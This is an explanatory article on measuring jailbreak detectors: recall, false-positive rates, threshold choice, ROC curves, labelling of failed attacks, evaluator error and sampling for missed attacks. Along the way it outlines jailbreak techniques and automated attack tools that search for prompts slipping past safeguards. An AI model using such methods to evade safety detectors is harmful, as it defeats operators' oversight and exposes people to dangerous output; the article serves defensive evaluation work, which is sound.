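# Recall and false positives in jailbreak detection: how to compare detectors and report the results

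## Recall, false-positive rate and the threshold that links them

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a language model to produce output it would normally refuse to give, such as instructions for a weapon or a ready-made phishing email. Some jailbreaks add a string of odd characters to the end of a forbidden request. Others wrap the request in a role-play, translate it into a language such as Zulu, where the model's safety training is limited, or split it into harmless-looking pieces and ask for them one at a time. Jailbreaks that share a method form an attack family. Jailbreak detection is the attempt to recognise these attacks as they happen, usually with a second system that runs alongside the model.

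This second system, the detector, reads a prompt, an exchange or a whole conversation and computes a score. A higher score means a closer resemblance to an attack, though a few authors reverse the scale. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags every item that scores above it. *SoK*, a survey of such defences by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), defines an attack as successful only if the detector lets it pass and the model still produces the harmful answer.

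The operator decides what happens after a flag. The simplest response is to block the request, so the user gets a refusal instead of the answer. The operator can also reroute the request. For example, Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to Claude Fable 5, and a less capable model may answer those they flag. A flag can also trigger a review by a person or by a slower, more accurate detector. In a cascade, a first detector that uses little compute passes some items to a better second one.

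Detectors make two kinds of error. If the detector misses an attack, the attacker may get the harmful output while the operator still believes that the defence works. If it flags a harmless conversation, a student or a nurse gets a refusal, a delay or an answer from a weaker model, and any human reviewer wastes time. Which error is worse depends on the harm in question. Anthropic began with a very broad biology detector on Fable 5 and accepted the false alarms, because the alternative was to hold the model back while research on a narrower detector continued. When users complained about a different set of Fable 5 safeguards, on AI development work, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that they might see more false positives while the company refined its detectors.

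### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

Every item in a test is either an attack or benign, and the detector either flags it or does not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN): a missed attack |
| Benign | false positive (FP): a false alarm | true negative (TN) |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that it flags:

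$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

Recall is also called the true-positive rate, the detection rate or, in statistics, power. Some papers report its complement, the false-negative rate, which is the share of attacks missed. Attack success rate is a different measure because it also depends on the model, which may refuse an attack that the detector missed.

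Recall uses only the top row of the table and FPR only the bottom row. Adding more attacks of the same kind to the test set therefore moves neither. Precision, the share of flagged items that are attacks, takes one cell from each row, and so it depends on the base rate, the share of attacks among all items. With $\pi$ for the base rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

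Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of items that are attacks. A detector with 64% recall at 5% FPR has a precision of 93% on a test set that is half attacks, but only about 1% on traffic in which one item in a thousand is an attack. Accuracy (the share of all items classified correctly) and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) also depend on the base rate. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) leave F1 out of *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* because misuse is rare in the world but common in any misuse benchmark.

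On live traffic nobody knows for certain which items are attacks, so a company can often measure only its block rate, the share of all traffic that its system flags or refuses. For a detector on its own the block rate follows from the same quantities:

$$\text{block rate} = \pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

When attacks are rare, false positives account for most of the block rate, so the block rate is close to the FPR. For any detector that does better than chance, the block rate is also at least as high as the FPR, so it can serve as an upper bound on the FPR, but it contains no information about recall.

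### Setting the threshold

Recall and FPR both depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises both, because the detector flags more attacks and more benign items. The recall and FPR at a given threshold together make up an operating point, so a recall figure is incomplete without the FPR at the same threshold.

The usual way to choose a threshold is to start from the FPR that the operator can afford. The operator collects a calibration set of benign items, scores all of them, and puts the threshold where only the permitted share lies above it. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write this as a quantile of the benign scores. For a calibration set $C$, a score $s(x)$ and a target rate $\alpha$, the threshold is

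$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

For a 1% target, that is the 99th percentile. Recall at a fixed FPR is then the share of attacks that score above $\tau_\alpha$.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses (2026)* uses a fairly large calibration set of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Each detector's threshold is the score that flags 1% of them, or 100 messages. Sampling error at that size is only about 0.2 percentage points either way. With 200 messages, only two would lie above the threshold, and chance could easily double the rate.

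Even with a large calibration set, a threshold gives the intended FPR only on traffic that resembles that set. On a second collection of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of benign prompts. This is the realised FPR, the rate a chosen threshold produces on benign traffic outside the calibration set. The gap between the intended and realised FPR can be much wider. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems (2026)*, a threshold of 0.018 taken from one dataset flagged all 120 benign sessions from another. Reporting a threshold as "0.018" or "the default threshold" is therefore useful to a reader only if someone has measured its FPR on a known kind of benign traffic.

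### An example with normal scores

A small model shows how far the choice of threshold alone can move a headline figure. Suppose that benign items have scores with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that attacks have scores with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The two bell curves overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. For a threshold $t$ and an attack mean $\mu$, with $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

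$$\text{FPR} = 1 - \Phi(t) \qquad \text{recall} = 1 - \Phi(t - \mu)$$

An FPR of 1% requires a threshold of $t = 2.33$. This is 0.33 standard deviations above the attack mean, and 37% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so recall is 37%. At an FPR of 5%, the threshold drops to 1.64, which is below the attack mean, and recall rises to 64%.

Now take a better detector, which gives attacks a mean score of 2.5 and leaves the benign scores where they were.

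| FPR | Threshold | Recall, old detector | Recall, new detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 28% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 57% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 80% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 76% | 89% |

Someone who reports the old detector's recall at 1% FPR one year and at 5% the next can announce a gain of 27 points by changing only the threshold. Using different thresholds can also hide an improvement. The new detector has 57% recall at 1% FPR and the old one has 64% at 5%, so a reader who sees only the recall figures will prefer the worse detector. A team that compares the new detector at 5% with the old one at 1% will claim a gain of 43 points, of which about 20 come from the detector and the rest from the threshold.

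A matched comparison removes the problem by setting both detectors to the same FPR on the same data and comparing recall. At 1% FPR, the new detector catches 57% of attacks and the old one 37%. At 5%, they catch 80% and 64%. A matched comparison can also fix recall and compare false alarms. To catch 64% of attacks, the old detector flags 5% of benign items and the new one only 1.6%. For an operator who has already chosen a level of recall, the second form is probably more useful, because it shows how many users the new detector would spare from false alarms.

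Real scores are less regular than this. Attacks from one family often get nearly the same score, so a small shift in the threshold can make a detector catch or miss the whole family. Tehabsim and colleagues found several families with much lower recall than normal curves of the same overall quality would predict. The percentages in the table therefore illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how a given detector will perform.

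### ROC curves, AUROC and the low end of the scale

One way to avoid choosing a threshold is to report all of them. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots recall against FPR as the threshold sweeps from its highest value to its lowest, from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. The area under the curve, AUROC, condenses it into one number:

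$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{recall}(f)\, df$$

where $f$ is the FPR. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. For normal scores with equal spread it works out as $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{2})$, which gives about 0.92 for the old detector and 0.96 for the new one.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so nobody can inflate it by moving one, and it ranks the two detectors in the example correctly. But it gives little weight to the low FPRs at which an operator might run a detector. FPRs of 1% or less span one hundredth of the width of the plot, so they can add at most 0.01 to the area. For the old detector, they contribute about 0.3% of the AUROC, while FPRs above 50%, at which the system would refuse most honest users, contribute 54%. In the example, AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.96 correspond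 to a 20-point difference in recall at 1% FPR, but with score distributions of another shape, the same AUROCs could correspond to no difference in recall at that FPR.

The alternative, reporting recall at a low fixed FPR, has long been common in computer security. Later papers tend to cite Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) for it. Their privacy paper, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, studies attacks that try to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker runs the detector in this case, but the arithmetic is the same as in jailbreak detection because most records in the world were not in the training data. A year earlier, *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) had complained that published results in this field were misleading because they lacked a false-alarm rate. Carlini and colleagues turned that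 complaint into a rule for evaluation. They describe low false-positive rates as a typical design goal in security and cite work on spam, malware, network intrusion and targeted phishing that goes back to 1998.

They argue against averages by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time on any given user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first seriously breaches the privacy of the users it identifies, while the second is practically worthless. They then showed the same problem with a real attack, which guesses that an image was in the training set when the model's error on it is low. This attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced test, but its recall was zero at an FPR of 0.1%.

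Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which stretch out the low end, and optionally adding the recall at one low FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%. The whole curve is important because two detectors' curves can cross, so one may have higher recall at an FPR of 0.1% and the other at 5%. An author who reports recall at only one FPR can choose the one that favors their detector.

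Research on jailbreak detection has adopted this method with looser limits on the false-positive rate (FPR). Limits of 1% and 5% are common, and Pramod and colleagues allow up to 10%. Carlini and colleagues considered rates between 3% and 40% too high to be practically meaningful, but they were writing about privacy attacks. A 10% rate is easier to defend when a flag leads to a quick second check rather than a refusal. For a service with a million benign conversations a day, even an FPR of 1% per conversation means 10,000 false alarms daily.

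### What counts as one item

Each of these rates is a share of some unit, and papers differ on which unit they use. It can be a message (one turn by the user or the model), an exchange (a user's message and the reply), a conversation, or a session. Most authors treat a session as a conversation with all its turns, and for an AI agent it also includes the agent's tool calls. The 1% in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* is a share of opening messages. *Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026)* describes a detector that reads the whole exchange, replacing an earlier pair that read inputs and outputs separately. *Constitutional Classifiers (2025)* gives a refusal rate on 5,000 conversations for that system's predecessor. Readers can compare such figures only after converting them to the same unit.

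The conversion can be large. Suppose that a detector scores every message, and that one flag is enough to stop the conversation. If the FPR per message is $p$ and the errors are independent, the FPR for a conversation of $n$ messages is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If false positives are independent across messages, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.5% per message has a $1 - 0.995^{20}$, or about 9.5%, chance of flagging a benign 20-message conversation at least once. At 100 messages, the chance is 39%. To hold the rate for a 20-message conversation at 0.5%, the operator would need a rate per message of about 0.025%, and the higher threshold would lower recall.

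Errors within a conversation are usually not independent, however, because the messages share a topic, a user and a style. A toxicologist who sets off a false alarm with one question is likely to set off another with the next, while a long conversation about holiday plans may set off none. False alarms therefore affect fewer conversations than the formula for independent errors predicts. With a false-positive rate of 0.5% per message and 20 messages per conversation, the share of conversations with a false alarm must lie between 0.5%, if the same conversations trigger the detector at every turn, and 10%, if no conversation triggers it twice. The formula gives a figure near the top of that range, which makes it a reasonable warning but a poor estimate. A good estimate requires counting the conversations that contain at least one false alarm.

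*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) tests two detectors on a dataset that contains each request both as one complete prompt and as a sequence of user turns. Qiu and Li chose thresholds on the complete prompts and applied the same thresholds to the conversations, counting a conversation as flagged if the detector flagged any turn. The first detector fits a standard statistical model to a numerical summary of the text. Its FPR rose from 10.67% on complete prompts to 100% on conversations. The second detector measures whether a text is closer to typical attacks or to typical benign inputs. Its FPR rose from 10.98% to 51.22% when it scored each turn alone, and to 21.95% when it scored each turn together with the user's earlier turns.

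Compounding is only part of the explanation. Qiu and Li set the thresholds on complete prompts, which differ from single turns taken from a request, and about half of their benign examples deliberately contain harmful vocabulary. But the result shows that a per-prompt FPR can be useless for predicting what users would experience. It also shows why accuracy is a poor summary, since the detector that flagged everything had a recall of 100% and an accuracy of 63.39%, which is the share of attacks in the test set.

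The cleaner approach is to calibrate on the unit that matters. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, define a false alarm as a safe sequence in which the score crosses the threshold at any step, and choose the threshold from whole sequences. One of their two procedures amounts to a simple rule. If $k$ of $n$ safe calibration sequences would raise an alarm, the threshold is acceptable as long as

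$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the FPR that the operator will tolerate. With 1,000 safe conversations and a tolerance of 1%, at most nine may trigger the detector. The rule needs no assumption about independence between messages, because the conversation is the item. It does need the calibration conversations to come from the same source as later traffic, and even then the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold can still overshoot. The other procedure gives a stronger guarantee in exchange for a higher bar and, typically, more data.

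Recall also depends on the unit. When one flag anywhere marks the whole conversation as caught, a detector gets many chances to catch an attack that unfolds over many turns, but the extra recall comes with extra false alarms. Some of those flags may also arrive too late to help. *SafeDream (2026)* therefore records the turn of the first flag, and notes that detectors which judge each reply separately can react only after harmful content has appeared. Pramod and colleagues count a detection only if the first flag falls within a window, from when an AI agent first commits to something harmful to when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag at message 71 would still count towards ordinary recall, even though the data has already been sent. Their best detectors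 reached an AUROC of 0.95 on attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent steps, but all the detectors they tested were poor at placing the first flag inside that window.

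## Which conversations count as attacks: two studies that label failed attempts differently

To compute a detector's recall, evaluators must first decide which items are attacks. This is hard because many jailbreak attempts fail, either because the model refuses or because its answer is too vague to help anyone. Evaluators can count these failed attempts as positives (items the detector should flag), count them as negatives (items it should not flag), or exclude them from the test. The choice changes the detector's recall, its FPR, or both.

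Two recent evaluations made different choices and arrived, by coincidence, at the same recall of 87.9%.

### Failed attempts as negatives

*NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) mainly describes a tool that finds jailbreaks automatically. The tool relies on a "safety alarm score" between 0 and 1, computed from a small set of the target model's internal units while the model reads the prompt and before it writes anything. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, benign prompts averaged 0.001 and undisguised harmful requests averaged 0.999. When Xu and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in jailbreak templates, failed attempts averaged 0.929 and successful ones 0.586. They attribute this to the template weakening the model's recognition of harmful intent without removing it.

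They turned this pattern into a detector that looks for scores in the middle. With $S$ for the safety alarm score, the detection score is

$$D = 1 - |2S - 1|$$

which equals 1 at $S = 0.5$ and falls to 0 at either end. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions therefore gets a detection score close to zero, and so does a request for a cake recipe.

Xu and colleagues combined each of 4,000 harmful prompts with one of 20 jailbreak templates, gave the combined prompts to the target model and judged its responses. They labeled successful jailbreaks as positives, and both failed attempts and ordinary benign requests as negatives. At an FPR of 5%, the detector caught 88.4% of successful jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B, 86.1% on DeepSeek-R1-14B and 89.3% on Gemma 3 4B, an average of 87.9%.

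This design suits an operator who wants to know whether a prompt will get past a particular model. If the model is going to refuse anyway, blocking the prompt prevents no harm. But the label then depends on the model as well as the prompt, so the same prompt can be a positive for one model and a negative for another. Of 4,000 attempts on each model, 14 succeeded on GPT-OSS-20B, 568 on DeepSeek-R1-14B, 894 on Llama and 1,550 on Gemma. An operator who updates the model therefore has to label the test set again.

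The 5% is also hard to translate into false alarms for honest users. On Llama, 3,106 failed attempts and 2,000 benign requests would make 5,106 negatives, of which a 5% FPR allows about 255 flags. Depending on how many of those flags fall on failed attempts, the detector could flag anywhere from none of the benign requests to nearly 13% of them. The true share is probably much closer to none, because the benign prompts score so near zero, but this can't be confirmed from the pooled rate alone.

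The other published figures suggest the actual mix was different. For Llama, Xu and colleagues report a precision of 0.884 and an F1 of 0.892, which imply a recall of about 90%. With 894 positives and 5,106 negatives, that precision and recall would require an FPR of about 2%. But recall can't be 90% at an FPR of 2% and 88.4% at 5%, because lowering the threshold to allow more false positives can't reduce recall. A test set with roughly as many positives as negatives would fit the figures better. It would also change what the 5% FPR means, depending on how many of the remaining negatives were failed attempts.

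### Failed attempts left out

0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty programme for jailbreaks, has a detector called SusFactor that reads only the user's prompt and scores it for malicious intent. In *SusFactor*, Silverstein, Golub and colleagues tested it on material from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that records whether each attack prompt worked on its target. They call it "methodologically unsound" to label the successful attacks malicious and the failed ones benign. A failed jailbreak still contains an overtly harmful request, which a good detector should flag, so this labelling would count every correct flag on a failed attempt as a false positive.

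They built the test set from 338 successful attacks and 100 benign requests instead. The attacks came from four configurations (three attack methods, one of them aimed at two different models), each applied to 100 harmful requests. That would make 400 attempts, so about 60 are missing from the test set. At its default threshold of 0.5, SusFactor missed 12.1% of the attacks, for a recall of 87.9%, and flagged 9% of the benign requests. The FPR is a rough estimate because with only 100 benign requests, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 5% to 16%.

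The argument behind the test is that a detector should flag failed attempts. That would make them positives, but Silverstein and colleagues left them out, so their 87.9% recall covers only successful attacks, as does the recall that Xu and colleagues report. "Successful" also has a weaker meaning here, mostly that an attack once worked on some model. Some of the attacks were labeled successful because they worked on Vicuna 13B or Llama 2 7B, models from 2023, and many would presumably fail on the model that a 0DIN customer wants to protect.

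### One set of flags, three pairs of figures

Invented counts show how much the labelling matters. Suppose that a test contains 10,000 conversations, and two detectors flag them as follows.

| | Conversations | Flagged by detector A | Flagged by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 1,000 | 800 | 880 |
| Failed attempts | 3,000 | 2,700 | 400 |
| Benign | 6,000 | 60 | 50 |

Detector A responds to harmful intent, which it finds more easily in the clumsy attempts that the model refuses. Detector B, like the one in *NeuronFuzz*, responds to signs that the attack will work. The rows of the next table use the same flags and differ only in how they treat the failed attempts.

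| Treatment of failed attempts | A: recall | A: FPR | B: recall | B: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negatives | 80% | 30.7% | 88% | 5.0% |
| Positives | 87.5% | 1.0% | 32% | 0.8% |
| Left out | 80% | 1.0% | 88% | 0.8% |

Detector A looks unusable when failed attempts are counted as negatives, although it flags only one honest user in a hundred. To get a 5% FPR under that labelling, an operator would have to raise A's threshold until it flagged at most 450 of the 9,000 negatives. That would lower recall on successful jailbreaks, and nearly all of the flags it removed would have been on people trying to attack the model. If failed attempts are counted as positives instead, detector B looks unusable.

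For an operator who only wants to stop harmful output, detector B is slightly better, and leaving out the failed attempts gives the right answer. The choice is different for a company that wants to notice attackers, for instance to suspend their accounts, because failed attempts are evidence of an attack and often come before a success. Xu and colleagues counted how many responses several automated attack tools drew from the target model before their first success. PAIR, which has a second language model rewrite the request until it works, needed 16 to 22 on average. LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates existing jailbreak templates, needed 180 to 304. Detector A would have many chances to flag such an attacker before any harm was done. But some attacks don't leave a series of failed attempts for the operator to see. *NeuronFuzz* searches on a copy of the model that the attacker controls, and needs only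 one response from the target model to confirm a success.

A study can serve both kinds of reader by reporting separate flag rates for successful jailbreaks, failed attempts and benign conversations. Readers can then work out the recall and FPR for the definition they need.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

To separate successful attacks from failed ones, someone has to judge the model's responses. Experts are slow and expensive, so most studies use an automated evaluator, a program that judges each response given the harmful request. The crudest kind searches the response for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any response without them as a success. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares this method with a language model judge on 38,947 judgments. The average attack success rate was 51.3% with the phrase search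 and 22.6% with the language model. The two methods ranked the tested models similarly, so the phrase search may be adequate for ranking models, but it would more than double the number of positives in a detector test.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six more careful evaluators with human labels. HarmBench uses a language model trained to recognise whether a response shows a given harmful behaviour. The JailbreakBench evaluator asks a general-purpose model for a verdict, and the JailbreakRadar evaluator does the same using three criteria. StrongReject first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, while JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of the response before judging them. Mu ran all of them except HarmBench on the same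 model, so that differences between the methods would show.

The comparison used two datasets. JailbreakQR has 400 request-response pairs, which three annotators marked as failed, partially successful or successful. Mu chose to count partial successes as positives. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, and humans marked 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. It is the harder set because refusals, which are easy to label, had already been removed.

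JADES came closest to the human labels on both datasets. It agreed with them on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva, and it wrongly marked 5.8% and 3.9% of the failures as successes, respectively. StrongReject followed with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement. The JailbreakBench evaluator agreed with the humans on 85.5% of JailMeter-Eva, but its precision was only 64.7%. The same team built JADES and JailbreakQR, so JADES's lead there is weaker evidence of its accuracy than its lead on JailMeter-Eva, which comes from a rival team.

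The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the counts on JailMeter-Eva. The JailbreakBench evaluator marked about 85 responses as successes, of which 55 were right and 30 wrong, and it missed 18 real ones. Its estimate of the attack success rate is still fairly close, 26% against a true 22%, because the two kinds of error partly cancel. In a detector test, however, both kinds count against the detector. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 73 conversations in which the jailbreak worked. Scored against the JailbreakBench evaluator's labels, it would catch 55 of 85 supposed attacks and flag 18 of 245 supposed failures, for a recall of 65% and an FPR of 7%. Even against JADES's labels, its recall would be only about 87%. The effect would be smaller on a test set that kept its refusals, but the error in the labels can easily be larger than a difference of a few points between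 detectors.

Evaluator mistakes matter more when failed attempts are labelled as negatives, because each mistake then gives an item the wrong label. Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by having two evaluators, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, judge each response and asking human annotators to settle disagreements, but no human saw the cases in which both evaluators made the same mistake. Mu points out that tools of this type estimate whether a text is harmful, not whether it fulfils the request. In the test by Silverstein and colleagues, a failed attempt mistaken for a success only adds another attack prompt to a set of attack prompts. A test that counts every attempt as an attack doesn't need an evaluator of responses.

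Tehabsim and colleagues took that last route in their study of detectors that read a model's internal signals, after checking the HarmBench evaluator's labels by hand. Of 40 completions it had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter test of whether the harm was actionable. Forty is a small sample, but the true share is unlikely to be above about 20%. Mu found that HarmBench agreed with human annotators on 88.3% of JailbreakQR, but those annotators applied a looser standard, so the two results are compatible. A response can comply with a harmful request and still be useless to anyone who wants to cause harm. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore present their recall as the share of attack prompts detected and make no claim about how much harm the detectors would prevent.

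### Missed attacks in live traffic

Evaluators know how many attempts a test contains if it was built from published prompts or from attacks that a company commissioned from red teamers, but they don't know how many occur in live traffic. Reviewers there usually read only the flagged conversations, so they can measure precision but can't count the attacks the detector missed.

Suppose that a detector flags 2,000 of 1,000,000 conversations, and reviewers find that 400 of these are attacks. They then review 1,000 of the 998,000 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find no attacks. This sounds reassuring, but it rules out very little. If a share $p$ of the unflagged conversations were attacks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which drops to 5% only when $p$ reaches about 0.3%. The review is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with anything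 up to about 3,000 missed attacks:

$$\frac{400}{400 + 3{,}000} \approx 12\% \;\le\; \text{recall} \;\le\; 100\%$$

Reviewing more random conversations raises the lower end of the recall range slowly. To show a recall of at least 80%, the operator would have to rule out more than 100 missed attacks, which would take about 30,000 reviews without finding an attack.

Social media companies have the same difficulty with posts that break their rules. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, discuss an EU law that requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, and argue that this should mean precision and recall. Recall, in their formulation, is the number of violations that the platform acted on, divided by the total number of posts times the prevalence of violations. Estimating the prevalence from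 a purely random sample can be extremely expensive. They propose stratified sampling, in which a trained model's scores divide the posts into bands and reviewers sample each band at its own rate. If band $h$ has $N_h$ unflagged items, and reviewers find $m_h$ violations among the $n_h$ they look at, the estimated number missed is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_h N_h \frac{m_h}{n_h}$$

The weights correct for the uneven sampling, so a band that reviewers sample heavily doesn't count for more than its size.

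Suppose that 20,000 of the jailbreak detector's unflagged conversations score fairly close to the threshold, and the other 978,000 score lower. The operator adds 1,000 reviews in the higher-scoring band, and reviewers find 15 attacks. This suggests that the band contains about 300 missed attacks, with a plausible range of 170 to 490. With at least 170 misses, recall can be no higher than about 70%. Another 1,000 reviews chosen at random from all 998,000 unflagged conversations would probably have found no attacks, because if 300 were missed, a random sample of that size contains none about three times in four.

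But the lower end of the range hasn't moved, because reviewing the high-scoring band doesn't limit how many attacks could be among the other 978,000 conversations. The bound of about 3,000 from the first review still stands, and recall is now between 12% and 70%. Finding one attack in the thousand or so low-scoring conversations reviewed would add about 1,000 to the estimate of missed attacks and cut the estimated recall from 57% to 24%. To raise the lower end, reviewers have to check more low-scoring conversations. If they checked 30,000 and found no attacks, at most about 100 could remain in that band, and the range for recall would narrow to roughly 40% to 70%. At that volume, a random sample of the same total size would do about as well. Sampling by score mainly helps a team that can review only a few thousand conversations, and it works only to the extent that missed attacks score higher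 than ordinary traffic. Attacks from a family that the detector doesn't recognise at all will be in the low-scoring band, though sorting by a different detector's scores may bring some of them to the top.

The sampling can also favour high scores within each band. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) draw items with a probability that depends on a score, then weight each error to correct for how much they over-sampled it. In a test on images of handwritten digits with 100 labels, this cut the mean squared error of the estimate to about one ninth of what random sampling gave, so a random sample would have needed roughly nine times as many labels for the same precision. The gains varied a good deal, and on another set of digits the score-based sampling did better without the bands. None of their six datasets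 involves jailbreaks, and the rarest errors they tried to count made up 0.44% of the items, compared with 0.03% for the missed attacks in the example above.

Automated labelling allows more conversations to be reviewed, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) combines score-based sampling with labels from a language model. But when attacks are very rare, this brings back the problem of evaluator error in a worse form. An evaluator that wrongly marks 1% of harmless conversations as attacks would produce about 300 false positives in 30,000 harmless conversations. Reviewers would have to check those 300 by hand before the recall estimate could be meaningful, and the estimate would still leave out any attacks the evaluator missed.

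## A two-stage detector on WildJailbreak: how much of the gain is a moved threshold

A matched comparison usually needs more than one operating point for at least one of the detectors, and a paper that tests each detector only at the threshold it shipped with doesn't supply them. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) publishes enough points to check a reported gain by hand. CTO is a small cybersecurity model from Alias Robotics, with about 4 billion parameters. One of the paper's many tests is jailbreak detection with a cascade, a design Anthropic also uses on its deployed models.

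The cascade catches 94.4% of attacks, and its first stage alone catches 88.9%. At the same FPR, that gain disappears.

### The test set and the two stages

The requests come from WildJailbreak, a dataset that Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) describe in *WildTeaming at Scale*. They extracted about 105,000 jailbreak tactics from real chat logs and clustered them into 5,700 distinct ones. They then used language models to rewrite plain harmful requests as jailbreaks, combining several tactics in each. The dataset also has "adversarial benign" requests, which look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful.

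Mayoral-Vilches used the WildJailbreak evaluation split, which has 2,000 adversarial harmful requests and 210 adversarial benign ones. The label depends on what the request asks for, so an attack counts as a positive whether or not it would have worked on any model. The test doesn't include ordinary conversations, and FPRs would probably be much lower on those because the benign requests here deliberately resemble harmful ones.

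In the first stage, the model reads the request with a question and the possible answers. A small added component compares the model's internal state at the end of this text with its state at each answer, and converts the comparison into a probability. The model generates no text, so this takes about 8 milliseconds. In the second stage, which Mayoral-Vilches calls the judge, the same model writes a verdict of at most eight tokens. The cascade sends a request to the judge when the first stage's score is between 0.3 and 0.7, which happens for about 34% of requests.

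| | Recall | Harmful flagged (of 2,000) | FPR | Benign flagged (of 210) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 1,778 | 6.7% | 14 |
| First stage, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 1,910 | 16.2% | 34 |
| Cascade | 94.4% | 1,888 | 14.8% | 31 |
| Judge alone | 96.6% | 1,931 | 14.3% | 30 |

The paper gives counts for the judge and rates for the rest, so the other harmful counts could be off by one.

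By recall alone, the cascade improves on the first stage at 0.3 by 5.5 points and misses half as many attacks. Mayoral-Vilches also reports the FPR, states that escalation "buys recall at the cost of false positives", and lists among the paper's limitations that the cascade does worse than the judge alone on both measures. The paper doesn't examine how many attacks the first stage would catch at the cascade's FPR.

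### The first stage at the cascade's false-positive rate

The cascade flags 31 benign requests. The first stage flags 14 at one threshold and 34 at the other, so 31 is 85% of the way from the first figure to the second. Going 85% of the way between the two recall figures gives

$$0.15 \times 88.9\% + 0.85 \times 95.5\% = 94.5\%$$

At an FPR of 14.8%, then, the first stage alone has a recall of about 94.5%, and the cascade has 94.4%.

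This interpolation is legitimate because an operator could achieve the result by applying the threshold of 0.2 to each request with probability 0.85 and the threshold of 0.3 otherwise. On average this flags 31 benign requests and about 1,890 harmful ones, two more than the cascade, a difference within the rounding of the published rates. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) gives the general rule that random switching between two thresholds can reach, in expectation, any point on the straight line between them on the ROC plot.

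Random switching would make a poor defence, since an attacker could resubmit a blocked request until it got through. A real operator would pick a single threshold slightly above 0.2, and its recall could fall above or below the interpolated line. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) notes that curves from real data are typically not concave. Where a curve dips below the line, random switching has higher recall than the single threshold. The interpolated figure is therefore a lower bound on the best recall the first stage can reach at that FPR, because random switching achieves it and a single threshold can exceed it where the curve rises above the line.

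### Why the judge added nothing

The cascade's rules explain the result. The cascade sends requests that score from 0.3 to 0.7 to the judge and flags any other request that scores at least 0.2, while the first stage in the bare comparison has a threshold of 0.3. The cascade therefore flags a request that scores 0.25 without sending it to the judge. The first stage would have flagged every request that goes to the judge at either threshold, so the judge can only remove flags.

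Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 flagged about 132 more harmful requests and 20 more benign ones. The judge then removed about 22 harmful requests and 3 benign ones from those flagged. All of the extra recall came from the lower threshold, and the judge reduced it, missing about 7.3 harmful requests for each false alarm avoided. Moving the threshold back up towards 0.3 misses 6.6 harmful requests for each false alarm avoided, and requires no judge.

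Mayoral-Vilches concludes that the cascade's advantage on this task is efficiency, because it generates text for only a third of requests. The cascade is more efficient than the judge alone, but the first stage on its own, with a threshold just above 0.2, does about as well as the cascade and generates no text.

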